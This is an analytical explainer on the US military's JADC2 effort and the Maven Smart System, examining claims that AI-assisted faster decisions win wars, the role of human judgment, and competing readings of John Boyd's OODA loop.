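# Decision speed and human judgment in the US military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)

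## What JADC2 is and what it promises commanders

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US military's effort to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and to use artificial intelligence to help commanders decide faster than an adversary. The Pentagon has worked on it since 2019, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. JADC2 includes software, networks, data standards, training and the rules on who may decide what, rather than being a single machine or program. Its supporters expect the side that decides faster to win. Its critics doubt that, and some also doubt that people can keep exercising real judgment at the pace the software allows.

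Two name changes can confuse newcomers. Officials now mostly write CJADC2. The extra C stands for "combined", the military's word for operations with allies, because the network is supposed to include allied as well as American command systems. In September 2025 President Trump authorized the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War, though only Congress can change its legal name. Both names remain in use, sometimes on the same page. *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, an official biography from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), has a "Department of Defense" banner above a text about the "Department of War".

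### The basic terms

Command and control, or C2, is the authority, staff, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0, Operations* (January 2025) defines C2 as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". The Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a digest of current doctrine, adds a method for delegating that authority, a process for turning decisions into actions, and the systems that carry orders. Most discussion of JADC2 concerns the systems, but delegation matters at least as much for speed, because a message that crosses the world in a second may still wait an hour for someone with the authority to answer it.

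A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Air Force doctrine describes the chain an enemy must complete to attack American forces, which involves detecting them, passing the information over its networks, deciding how to engage, and firing. Breaking any step stops the attack, while shortening one makes it happen sooner. Sensor-to-shooter time, the usual measure of how long the chain takes, starts when a sensor detects the target. Some people end the measurement when a commander orders the strike and others when the weapon fires or lands, so two figures with the same label may not be comparable.

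An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data, flags possible targets or proposes plans, which soldiers call courses of action, for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human step. Most of the software in JADC2 is decision support. An air-defense battery whose crew must approve each shot the software recommends is using decision support, but if the crew sets the same battery to fire at anything that matches a profile, it becomes an autonomous weapon. The difference may be small in practice if the crew has only two seconds to approve each shot. Part of this problem is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. US policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"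 over the use of force.

### Sense, make sense, act

The Pentagon's main public statement of JADC2 is the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), released that March, nearly a year after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the full strategy. The eight-page summary disappointed people who wanted to know how the services would make JADC2 work. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy*, a trade journalist called it "a bit of a damp squib". It is more useful as a record of what the department promised and where in the process it expected to gain time.

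The department divides C2 into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and sharing data from every domain and from friendly, hostile and neutral sources. A ship's radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted radio call should all reach the same place. This saves time mainly by cutting the hours lost when one service's equipment cannot read another's data.

"Make sense" means analyzing that data to understand what is going on and to predict what the adversary will do. The department brings in AI here to "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle". Machines are to pull data straight from the sensors, combine it and process it without a person handling each item. The summary puts counting vehicles in a photograph and working out what an enemy general intends by moving them under the same heading, without treating them separately, though only the count has a checkable answer.

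"Act" covers both making a decision and sending it out. The department says this function combines "the human elements of decision-making" with the technical means to understand and predict an adversary. It includes planning and decision-support software, as well as mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what a senior commander wants to achieve and leaving them to work out how. The department wants subordinates to be able to act on the commander's aims when communications fail or there is no time to ask. Mission command is therefore also a way to act faster, and it depends more on trained people and trust than on software.

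The department's boldest proposal for speed is in a later passage on the "human enterprise". It argues that data threatens to overwhelm the force and that existing organizations and decision processes are too slow. AI tools, it says, will therefore create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" that allow rapid decisions from the strategic level down to the units in contact. The department gives no example, but a theater commander might rule in advance that if a certain type of missile launcher appears inside a certain area, a ship's captain may strike it and a cyber unit may jam its radar without asking headquarters again. The commander would still have exercised judgment, but days or weeks earlier and about a type of event, without seeing the particular launcher or what was parked beside it. The quality of that judgment would depend on how well the commander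 foresaw the cases that later arose.

JADC2's overall aim is to be able to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described conflict as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). On the simplest reading, a force that completes its loop first leaves the enemy responding to a situation that no longer exists. The Defense Department wants the commander's cycle to run "faster relative to adversary abilities", so a two-hour decision is fast enough against an opponent who needs six hours, and cutting it to two minutes would bring no further advantage by this measure alone.

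The word "judgment" does not appear in the summary, though the document does discuss people as decision-makers to support and leaders to train. The omission may not mean much, since the summary is only eight pages long and the Pentagon's rule on judgment is in a separate directive on autonomous weapons. Still, the summary is the department's main public account of JADC2, and it explains what would speed up a decision but not how a commander would recognize one that should be made more slowly.

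### Three official terms, and whether they mean speed

The summary repeats the phrase "information and decision advantage" without defining it, and definitions elsewhere disagree. Brian Price, who teaches at the Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, collected several in *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024), where he sets the Air Force's 2021 definition beside a passage from Joint Publication 3-0, the joint doctrine for campaigns and operations. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made the Army's rival term, "decision dominance", public in Breaking Defense's *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'*. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon wants decision advantage* (2026) shows current usage.

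| Term and origin | Reported by | What it consists of | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision dominance, General Murray, March 2021 | Breaking Defense | Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and assessing "faster and more effectively than any adversary" | Speed first, then quality |
| Decision advantage, Air Force doctrine, November 2021 | Price | Situational understanding, with the ability to exchange information and to make and communicate decisions | Understanding; no word about speed |
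| Timely decisions, Joint Publication 3-0, June 2022 | Price | Leaders deciding "at the speed required to outpace adversaries", on the basis of a shared picture | Speed, with understanding as the precondition |
| Information and decision advantage, Pentagon officials, July 2026 | Air Force Times | Making informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary" | Speed and accuracy together |

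A commander who decides slowly but has a more accurate picture than the enemy has decision advantage in the Air Force's 2021 sense, yet may fall short of dominance in Murray's. If staffs in an exercise finish their plans in half the time, that counts as progress toward the joint doctrine's goal but is almost no evidence of progress toward the Air Force's. Restatements also tend to leave out the quality of decisions. Murray called the Army's wording "a developing definition", as Breaking Defense reported, and the U.S. Army's *AFC's Murray talks leading modernization, decision dominance* omits the words "and more effectively", leaving only speed.

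Price objects instead that a decision gives no advantage until somebody acts on it. To Price, what matters is initiative, the ability to make the other side respond, and good awareness of the situation cannot replace understanding in the leaders who have it. Price also quotes an older definition by the intelligence writers John MacGaffin and Peter Oleson, in which the advantage is being better informed than the opponent. That definition also leaves out speed, which seems to have become central as the term moved from intelligence work to directing forces, though the Air Force's version is an exception.

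A third term, "decision superiority", is less clearly defined than the other two. Price found it in a 2020 Air Force briefing graphic on JADC2, which gives forces the mission of blunting an enemy advance with "overwhelming decision superiority" but does not explain the phrase. It was still in use in May 2026, when an Army conference held a panel on it. *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, an article from the military news service DVIDS, reports that Major General John Cogbill told the audience AI is a great tool but "cannot replace the command responsibility".

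Of these definitions, the one that most emphasizes understanding comes from a 2021 Air Force publication that the service no longer listed as current doctrine by April 2026. When the Air Force rewrote its operations doctrine in January 2025, it moved the material on all-domain operations into the new text in order "to eventually rescind" the 2021 publication, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-0, Operations*. The new text keeps "decision advantage" as a goal and describes JADC2 as the art and science of decision-making "to rapidly translate decisions into action". The 2020 wording that Price quotes is nearly the same but lacks "rapidly". One adverb is weak evidence of a change in thinking, though it matches the emphasis on speed in most of the other official language.

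The Army still uses the term "decision dominance." In June 2025 its operations chief, Lieutenant General Joe Ryan, called it "perhaps our greatest lethality advancement today" and tied it to the service's new command software, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army Seeks ‘Decision Dominance’ Over Fast-Moving Enemy*. Joint Publication 3-0 still appears in the Air Force's 2026 chart of joint doctrine, but the chart does not list the edition, so it is unclear from the chart whether the Joint Staff has kept the 2022 passage.

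### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the software that comes closest to putting all this in front of a commander. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The Marine Corps describes it as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

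Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly forces and other data on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts can check those labels. A user then selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Large language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and can suggest courses of action. Nearly the whole kill chain runs through one program, but a person picks the target and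 gives the order, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The best support for this is a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, the process can be made much faster without reducing the time people spend thinking. However, Cukor's figure is an estimate from an interview, and CSIS offers no measurement of how good the resulting decisions are. The argument also assumes that commanders will use the hours they save to think, when they could equally use them to pursue more targets.

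Use of Maven has grown very quickly from more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become 50,000 by January 2026 and pass 100,000 by the summer, even without a war. Mazol did not explain what counts as a user. On October 1, 2026, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands on every network they have permission to use. Previously, only certain units could use it, and only on one secret network. About 5,500 Marines had used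 it in the month before an August training summit, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

Not all of these people are choosing targets. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, now sees uses for Maven in logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He has also said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO allies use it too, and Poland has signed a contract for its own copy (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

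In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and wrote that "AI-enabled decisionmaking" should be the cornerstone of the strategy for CJADC2. But in April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals.

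## The case that deciding faster wins

Senior officers have kept backing CJADC2, despite its loose definitions and missing framework, because they think a slow headquarters will lose to a strong enemy. When the Pentagon released its strategy summary in March 2022, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aim was "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", according to the trade publication C4ISRNET. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led the work on the Joint Staff, had told reporters the previous June that acting "at the speed of relevance" was "what makes this different". Diplomatic Times' *Pentagon Seeks Advanced Command, Control Solution To Link Data Networks To Warfighters* (2021) reports that Crall contrasted this with the Cold War, when forces had time to act. The contrast fits armies and fleets better than nuclear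 missiles, which even then could travel between the superpowers in only about half an hour.

Officials now put the case more strongly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told military lawyers in August that warfare is converging on "decision superiority", which means observing, deciding, acting and learning "faster than the adversary". In *Opening Remarks at the 37th International Military Law and Operations Conference*, Paparo (2026) said that "whoever employs these tools best will be able to prevail". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it more bluntly, writing that "speed wins" in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. But he was writing mainly about how fast the department adopts AI. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he judges that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect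 alignment", a term he leaves undefined. The strategy adds little to the argument about battle, because a department can adopt software quickly and still make decisions slowly with it.

The argument for deciding faster has four parts: some targets soon disappear, some attacks arrive too quickly for a slow defense, staffs cannot read all the data they collect, and China and Russia mean to disable American command systems.

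### Targets that move

In 2020, General Murray of Army Futures Command said that when the opponent was Iraq, the Army could probably afford to spend tens of minutes getting from a spotted target to a hit, but that against Russia or China "it's not going to be tens of minutes". The Army was then linking satellites, drones and ground sensors to a command post in Washington State that would choose a weapon for each target. Murray reported "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in under 20 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Those 20 seconds end when the gun fires, while the tens of minutes in the Iraq example end when the round lands, so the difference is smaller than it sounds, though still large.

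Deciding faster could help the military hit targets that move. Suppose a missile launcher drives to a firing point and stays for an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 15 minutes. Its chance of leaving in the next minute is then the same however long it has been there, and the probability that it is still there *t* minutes after a sensor spots it is e^(−t/15). A headquarters that needs 14 minutes to get a weapon onto the target finds the launcher still there 39 percent of the time. One that needs 20 seconds finds it there 98 percent of the time, and so hits two and a half times as many launchers with the same sensors and weapons. Both would hit a fixed building every time, so the extra speed wouldn't help.

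Most of the benefit comes from cutting the process to two minutes. A headquarters that fast catches the launcher 88 percent of the time, which achieves 48 of the possible 59 percentage points of improvement. Cutting the last 100 seconds adds only about ten more. The result also depends on how launchers behave. If every launcher stayed exactly 15 minutes and the sensor always saw it arrive, the 14-minute headquarters would do as well as the 20-second one.

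### Missiles, drones and unread data

A defender has less choice about timing, because the incoming weapon determines how long there is to respond. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led both Northern Command, which defends US territory, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, argued in 2020 that new weapons strain the military's ability to react at all. In *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, he wrote that seeing a missile and having an interceptor able to stop it don't help a force that "cannot process the information in time to execute". General Gregory Guillot, who now holds both posts, told the Senate in March 2026 that China and Russia are working on missiles that travel part of the way in orbit. Russia's could approach from the south, where Russia hopes to avoid older American warning radars, according to *Statement of General Gregory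 M. Guillot* (2026).

Cheap drones leave even less time to decide. Paparo told the lawyers that they compress decisions "from days and hours down to minutes and seconds". A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour that a radar first detects 5 kilometers away arrives in 100 seconds, so permission that takes two minutes to get would come too late. At a missile-defense conference in 2026, someone asked Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, Guillot's deputy, whether NORAD had the sensors, authorities and decision speed to handle a swarm of cheap drones launched from in or near the country. 256 Today's *'We are ill-equipped'* reported that he answered "No". His answer covered sensors and legal authority as well as speed, and quicker decisions would not help a base whose radar never detected the drones.

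Once a missile is in the air, the defender has to respond before it arrives, and the speed of the enemy's staff no longer matters. This part of the case would therefore hold even if the idea of getting inside an adversary's decision cycle turned out to be wrong.

The argument about data starts from how little of it people see. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded Northern Command and NORAD between O'Shaughnessy and Guillot, reported in *New Tools to Create Time and Information* (2021) that operators saw only 2 percent of what homeland-defense radars collected. Much of the rest was presumably birds, weather and ordinary air traffic, so operators were not necessarily missing 98 percent of what mattered. O'Shaughnessy gives a better example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Northern Command ran the military's response inside the United States. Staff at each level copied figures into spreadsheets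 and slides and passed them up the chain of command. The work took hundreds of hours, and the reports were "too stale to be useful" by the time they were finished.

Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through data much faster than people can, as Task & Purpose (2026) reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the 2026 campaign against Iran, said that AI tools let leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the Army War College's press, argues that extra information improves a decision only up to a point and then makes it worse, so software that selects what a commander needs could make decisions both faster and better. This is probably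 the most attractive version of the case, because the time saved would otherwise go to reading and copying. Such software also gives a good deal of power to whoever designs how it selects information, since a commander cannot weigh a report that it left out.

### An enemy that attacks the command system

Advocates also point to what China is building. The Chinese military's core concept for a war with the United States is "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). It calls for a networked command system that would look for weak points in the American system and bring forces from every domain to bear on them, with AI speeding up the analysis and the decisions. The research organization RAND (2026) also finds that the Chinese military is focused on putting AI into its kill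 chains. The Pentagon expects that early in a war, China would launch cyberattacks on the networks that carry American command, intelligence and logistics, partly to slow decisions in Washington. The evidence on Russia comes from the war in Ukraine, where its jamming has cut units off and left junior leaders to make serious decisions with little guidance, according to Air Force Times.

These threats support two different remedies. American commanders have reason to decide faster if China can decide quickly, but if China can cut the network, the United States needs a force that works without one. A headquarters that relies on instant data may be worse off than a slow one when the data stops. Murray warned in 2020 that JADC2 would be narrower than the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter, because in a contested environment "we just won't have wide open pipes to push data through".

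Analysts at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that China has spent years preparing to counter the usual American way of fighting, and that new American weapons will not arrive in enough numbers before 2030 to change the balance. Even a much larger force would be hard to move across the Pacific and supply. They say the United States can, in the meantime, combine its existing forces in new ways, quickly enough that Chinese planners cannot be sure what they will face. A missile battery that might get its targeting data from a ship, an aircraft or a satellite is harder to plan against than one that relies on its own radar.

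In this argument, speed makes up for a shortage of ships and aircraft, and is meant to deter a war by making its outcome harder to predict. The analysts want speed with a direction, which they call "velocity". Pentagon leaders would define the operational problems, and units in the field would develop the concepts and technology to solve them. The argument is hard to test because it depends on what Chinese planners find uncertain, which only those planners know.

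### Faster warning as a way to buy time

Northern Command's generals argue that speed can give leaders more time to think. VanHerck wrote in 2021 that a commander never has enough information, or enough time to think about it. On this view, machines should detect an adversary's preparations earlier and staffs should assemble options faster, so that leaders have longer to choose among them. A U.S. Northern Command summary describes the command's experiments as "enabling faster decision making, thus creating decision space for senior leaders".

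Suppose analysts normally notice an enemy build-up two days before the enemy is ready to attack, and the commands then take a day to agree on options, leaving leaders one day to decide. If software flags the build-up two days earlier, and shared planning tools cut the staff work to three hours, leaders have nearly four days to decide. Most of that gain comes from the earlier warning, and faster staff work adds less than a day.

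In Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021), VanHerck explained how such warnings work. Software learns, for example, how many cars usually stand in a parking lot near a foreign base. When the number changes by more than a set amount, it alerts an operator, who can send a satellite to look closer. In a spring 2021 experiment with all 11 of the military's combatant commands, the tools detected a build-up of aircraft at a rival's base in historical data. Every command received the alert at once and proposed responses, and a lead commander chose among them. The staff later ran the tools on data available before a recent world crisis, which VanHerck did not name, and found that the tools would have produced usable warning two to three days sooner than the usual methods.

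VanHerck saw the obvious problem that his staff already knew the crisis had happened. To guard against this, they put in the available data broadly instead of picking out the telling items. That helps, but it doesn't show how often the same tools would have raised an alarm when nothing followed. Software that watches 1,000 sites and wrongly flags each of them once in 100 days produces ten false alerts a day. An alert only prompts a closer look, so false ones at first waste satellite time and attention. The greater harm comes later, when operators stop taking the alerts seriously.

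O'Shaughnessy describes a prediction that proved correct. In April 2020, a model that forecast two weeks ahead predicted an outbreak around Stamford, Connecticut, and Northern Command sent medical teams. The teams were already in place when new cases there rose from 412 on April 19 to 2,109 by April 22. He mentions no predictions that failed, so the success rate is unknown. Unlike a virus, an army can also deliberately mislead a model, for example by moving its cars when it knows someone is counting them.

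VanHerck thought extra time could mean "the difference between peaceful resolution and unintentional escalation", because leaders could send diplomats, or move forces early enough to discourage an attack. This is the advocates' most appealing claim. In Murray's case, the headquarters hunting a launcher uses the minutes it saves to shoot sooner, whereas VanHerck's leaders are supposed to use the days they save to deliberate. But the software cannot make them do so, and they could equally use the warning to strike first.

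Paparo's annual statements to Congress changed emphasis between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he wanted to decide and act faster than any adversary "to reduce the risk of miscalculation", in a passage reproduced in SLDinfo's *The U.S. Approach to Defense and Deterrence in the Indo-Pacific*. In 2026 the purpose was "to obtain first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation" (Paparo, 2026, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*). Speed was first presented as a way to prevent miscalculation, but a year later miscalculation was a danger to manage while getting ahead.

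### What has to be true

Faster decisions bring the promised advantage only if the software identifies targets correctly. Suppose that of 100 alerts in the launcher example, 80 are launchers and 20 are ordinary trucks that come and go at the same rate. A headquarters that strikes everything within 20 seconds hits about 78 launchers and 20 trucks. If it takes two minutes, and a careful look rules out 15 of the trucks, it hits 70 launchers and four trucks. Whether hitting eight more launchers justifies hitting some 15 more trucks depends on what the launchers were about to fire and who was in the trucks, and sensor-to-shooter time measures neither.

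Faster decisions don't help if no suitable weapon is in range or none is left, and they help less when the weapon takes longer to arrive. If the missile's flight adds ten minutes for both headquarters and the missile cannot change course, the slow headquarters hits the launcher 20 percent of the time and the fast one 50 percent. The fast headquarters still hits two and a half times as often, but its advantage drops from 59 percentage points to 30.

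The broader claim that speed defeats an enemy's plans as well as its launchers holds only if those plans depend on timing. An invasion of Taiwan would, because ships must load, cross and unload in sequence, and a defender who disrupts one step early can spoil the ones that follow. An hour's delay would hurt an enemy far less often if it were dug in behind minefields or meant to win by outlasting its opponent.

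## Boyd's OODA loop and the dispute over its meaning

The idea that speed can defeat an enemy's plans as well as its launchers owes much to John Boyd. When Pentagon officials write about acting inside an adversary's decision cycle, they usually mean finishing their own cycle first. Several people who have studied Boyd closely think this misreads him, and others think he was a poor guide under any reading. Boyd, who died in 1997, published nothing formally. He left one short essay and hundreds of briefing slides, which he revised constantly, so each side can find lines to quote.

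### From the dogfight to the headquarters

Boyd taught air combat at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School and later helped design the F-15 and F-16. His theory grew partly out of the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did far better than the pilots of Soviet-built MiG-15s. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga 2025), Boyd credited good training, a cockpit with a clear view that let the pilot spot the enemy early, and an aircraft that could switch quickly between maneuvers. He called these switches "fast transients". The view helped the pilot see, the training helped him understand, and the aircraft helped him act, but none of these advantages required him to decide faster.

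Speed could be a handicap. An aircraft in a level turn at speed *v*, pulling *n* times the force of gravity, flies a circle of radius *v*²/(*g*√(*n*² − 1)). At 6 g, a fighter moving at 200 meters a second needs a radius of about 690 meters, and one moving at 300 meters a second needs about 1,550. The faster fighter also takes 32 seconds to complete the circle, against 22 for the slower one, which can therefore turn inside it. In *Living With Fog and Friction*, Pietrucha (2016), an Air Force colonel, uses this to explain Boyd's most famous phrase, getting inside an opponent's loop. Pietrucha argues that the phrase means doing things the opponent has difficulty reacting to, and that it has very little to do with how fast one decides.

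Boyd himself gave speed a larger role than that. Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is the posthumous edition of his briefings, and it includes "Patterns of Conflict", a long survey of military history that extends the idea from aircraft to armies. To win, he wrote, a force needs a quicker "tempo or rhythm" than its enemy or, "better yet", a way inside the enemy's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He reasoned that an enemy facing quick, irregular moves cannot form a mental picture that fits them and becomes confused. The words "better yet" imply that getting inside the enemy's loop means more than going through one's own loop faster, and much of the later dispute is about how much more.

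Boyd (1987) applied the loop to headquarters in a briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*. He began with a run of American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, two command exercises, and Desert One, the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. He said the military had responded by buying more sensors, computers, satellites and fusion centers, "all tied into one giant fully informed, fully capable C&C system". Boyd thought the military was relying on hardware where it should have relied on people. The passage brings to mind JADC2, which the Pentagon began more than thirty years later.

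Boyd wanted people with different skills to face a variety of situations together, often enough that they came to picture events in similar ways and needed to tell each other less. He expected such a force to gain "both quickness and security", presumably because sending fewer messages takes less time and gives the enemy less to intercept. He thought a headquarters that attended mainly to its own internal workings would lose touch with events and break down. At the end of the briefing, he proposed replacing "command and control", the phrase in its title, with "appreciation and leadership".

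Boyd's fullest example comes from the historian Martin van Creveld. In the June 1967 war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish spent most of his time at his subordinates' command posts or flying between them, because he saw no substitute for looking a subordinate in the eye. He also had staff officers in half-tracks following two of his divisions, and a signals team that listened to the divisions' radio networks around the clock. Once, by listening in himself, he corrected an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. Boyd admired Gavish, who had several independent ways to check a report. Gavish used plenty of equipment, so Boyd cannot have objected to communications as such.

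### The circle and the full diagram

Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd never drew the loop as the four-step circle most people know. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, reproduces a much more complicated diagram based on a 1992 sketch in the Marine Corps archives. Boyd's final version appears in *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 1995), a four-slide briefing that he called "the big squeeze".

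Suppose a drone shows forty trucks leaving a town at night. In Boyd's full diagram, the commander observes the trucks along with other incoming information, then orients by interpreting them as a retreat, a supply run or a feint. Boyd listed five elements of orientation: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the process of pulling ideas apart and recombining them. The commander's interpretation informs a decision, which Boyd labeled a hypothesis, and the decision leads to an action, which he labeled a test. If the commander sends a patrol into the town and nobody shoots at it, that result becomes a new observation and is evidence for a retreat.

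Two more arrows, both labeled "implicit guidance and control", lead from orientation. One goes back to observation. For example, an officer who believes the enemy is retreating will send the next drone along the road west and leave the woods to the south unwatched. The other skips decision and goes directly to action, as when an experienced crew takes cover without weighing the alternatives. Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the main point of effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

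Speed means something different in each drawing. In the circle, the time for one lap is the sum of its four steps. If observing takes 10 minutes, orienting 20, deciding 5 and acting 25, the lap takes an hour, and a staff can cut it to 50 minutes either by halving the time for orientation or by getting the aircraft there ten minutes sooner. The full diagram has no lap to time, because the steps overlap and some actions skip the decision. Hurrying orientation also harms the other steps, because it misdirects the sensors as well as the weapons.

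### How the circle entered doctrine

Boyd had his greatest effect on the US Marine Corps. He lectured to its new officers for five years, and he, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly were largely responsible for the Corps adopting maneuver warfare, which aims to disrupt an enemy's ability to respond rather than wear down its forces. The Marines' basic manual, *Warfighting*, draws on his ideas. His talks with Army generals influenced AirLand Battle, the Army's 1980s plan for fighting the Soviet Union in Europe.

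Boyd's loop lost detail as it moved up to joint policy, where orientation became just another step to complete quickly. Brown and Osinga report that in *Joint Vision 2010* the Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning that American forces would "observe, orient, decide, and act much more quickly than our opponents". General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, also spoke of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle.

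Price finds that the JADC2 documents are built around the loop and assume that acting faster on fuller information is necessary and inevitable. He accepts the loop as a model but thinks Boyd would have challenged the assumption. The JADC2 graphic that Price reproduces shows a five-step cycle of understand, decide, direct, employ and assess, in which "understand" covers both observing and orienting. The Pentagon similarly describes orientation, which it calls "make sense", mainly as analysis of data, which software can speed up. Boyd's account of orientation also includes experience and tradition, which people have before any data arrives.

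### Tempo, timing and the enemy's picture

Brown is a Marine officer, and Osinga is a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd. Their book stresses adaptation over speed. Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd on some of his papers, makes a related point in a paper that circulates online (Richards 2018). He quotes a summary in which "operating inside" the loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend. Speed is still part of that definition, but it is relative to the opponent's comprehension.

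Price builds on one of Boyd's slides, which describes trapping the adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". He reads the list as a scale from mildest to worst, though Boyd never called it one. On this reading, a force can gain a good deal without causing panic, because an enemy who is merely unsure takes longer to orient. Price would also attack the connections between enemy units and feed the units false information, instead of always trying to destroy them.

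A force can therefore gain relative speed without hurrying its own staff. If two headquarters each need six hours to respond to the other, one can double its relative speed either by cutting its own time to three hours or by confusing the enemy into needing twelve. The second method leaves its own officers their full six hours to think, and it opens a gap of six hours instead of three. Boyd wanted both, and wrote of compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's. JADC2's public strategy discusses compressing one's own time much more than stretching out the adversary's.

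In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Luft (2023), a Canadian officer, gives NATO's definition of tempo as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy" and splits tempo into speed and timing. He illustrates timing with a boxer who throws a jab and then a cross. Between the two punches the boxer is open, and an opponent who hits then can break up the combination without having faster hands. Luft adds that if a commander has misread the situation, faster processing may only bring the wrong action sooner. He cites General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which drew China into the war. Joint planning doctrine also tells commanders that a slower pace may sometimes serve them better.

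In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, a former Pentagon colleague of Boyd's, describes a contest in which side B has the faster loops but acts in the wrong direction, which helps side A. Spinney thinks Boyd would say A had the "quicker" loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events. His example is the deception before D-Day, which was meant to make the Germans misplace their forces. Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”*, replies that there is little evidence the deception meaningfully affected German deployments. William Lind, a longtime writer on maneuver warfare, answered Kummer with a different example, the Taliban. Lind wrote that their loop was so slow as to be almost geological, and that they won because they could wait for a decision and the Americans could not.

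This defense of Boyd makes his theory much harder to test. If the side with slower loops can still be said to have the quicker loop because it was in control, then "quicker" comes close to meaning "winning", and no battle could count against the theory. Evidence can refute the four-step version, which holds that the side with the shorter cycle tends to win. The richer version is more believable, but to test it, researchers would have to record what each commander believed at given moments in a battle and compare it with where the forces really were, without looking at who won.

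### The critics

Jim Storr, a British Army officer, denied that there is any loop to speed up. He reasoned that if a division, a formation of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, its loop must last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions reacted far faster than that in the 1991 Gulf War and later operations. Storr's explanation is that observing, orienting and acting all go on continuously, without waiting for the last operation to finish, and commanders make decisions now and then as a result.

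Storr is right that the OODA process is not circular. His 36 hours measure how long one operation takes from start to finish, not how often a division can change its plan. A staff that can issue new orders every three hours will respond well within that time. Most of Boyd's defenders would agree, because orientation runs continuously in the full diagram, and Boyd told audiences that it was a process and that "you're always orienting". The example is a stronger objection to a headquarters that counts completed loops than to Boyd.

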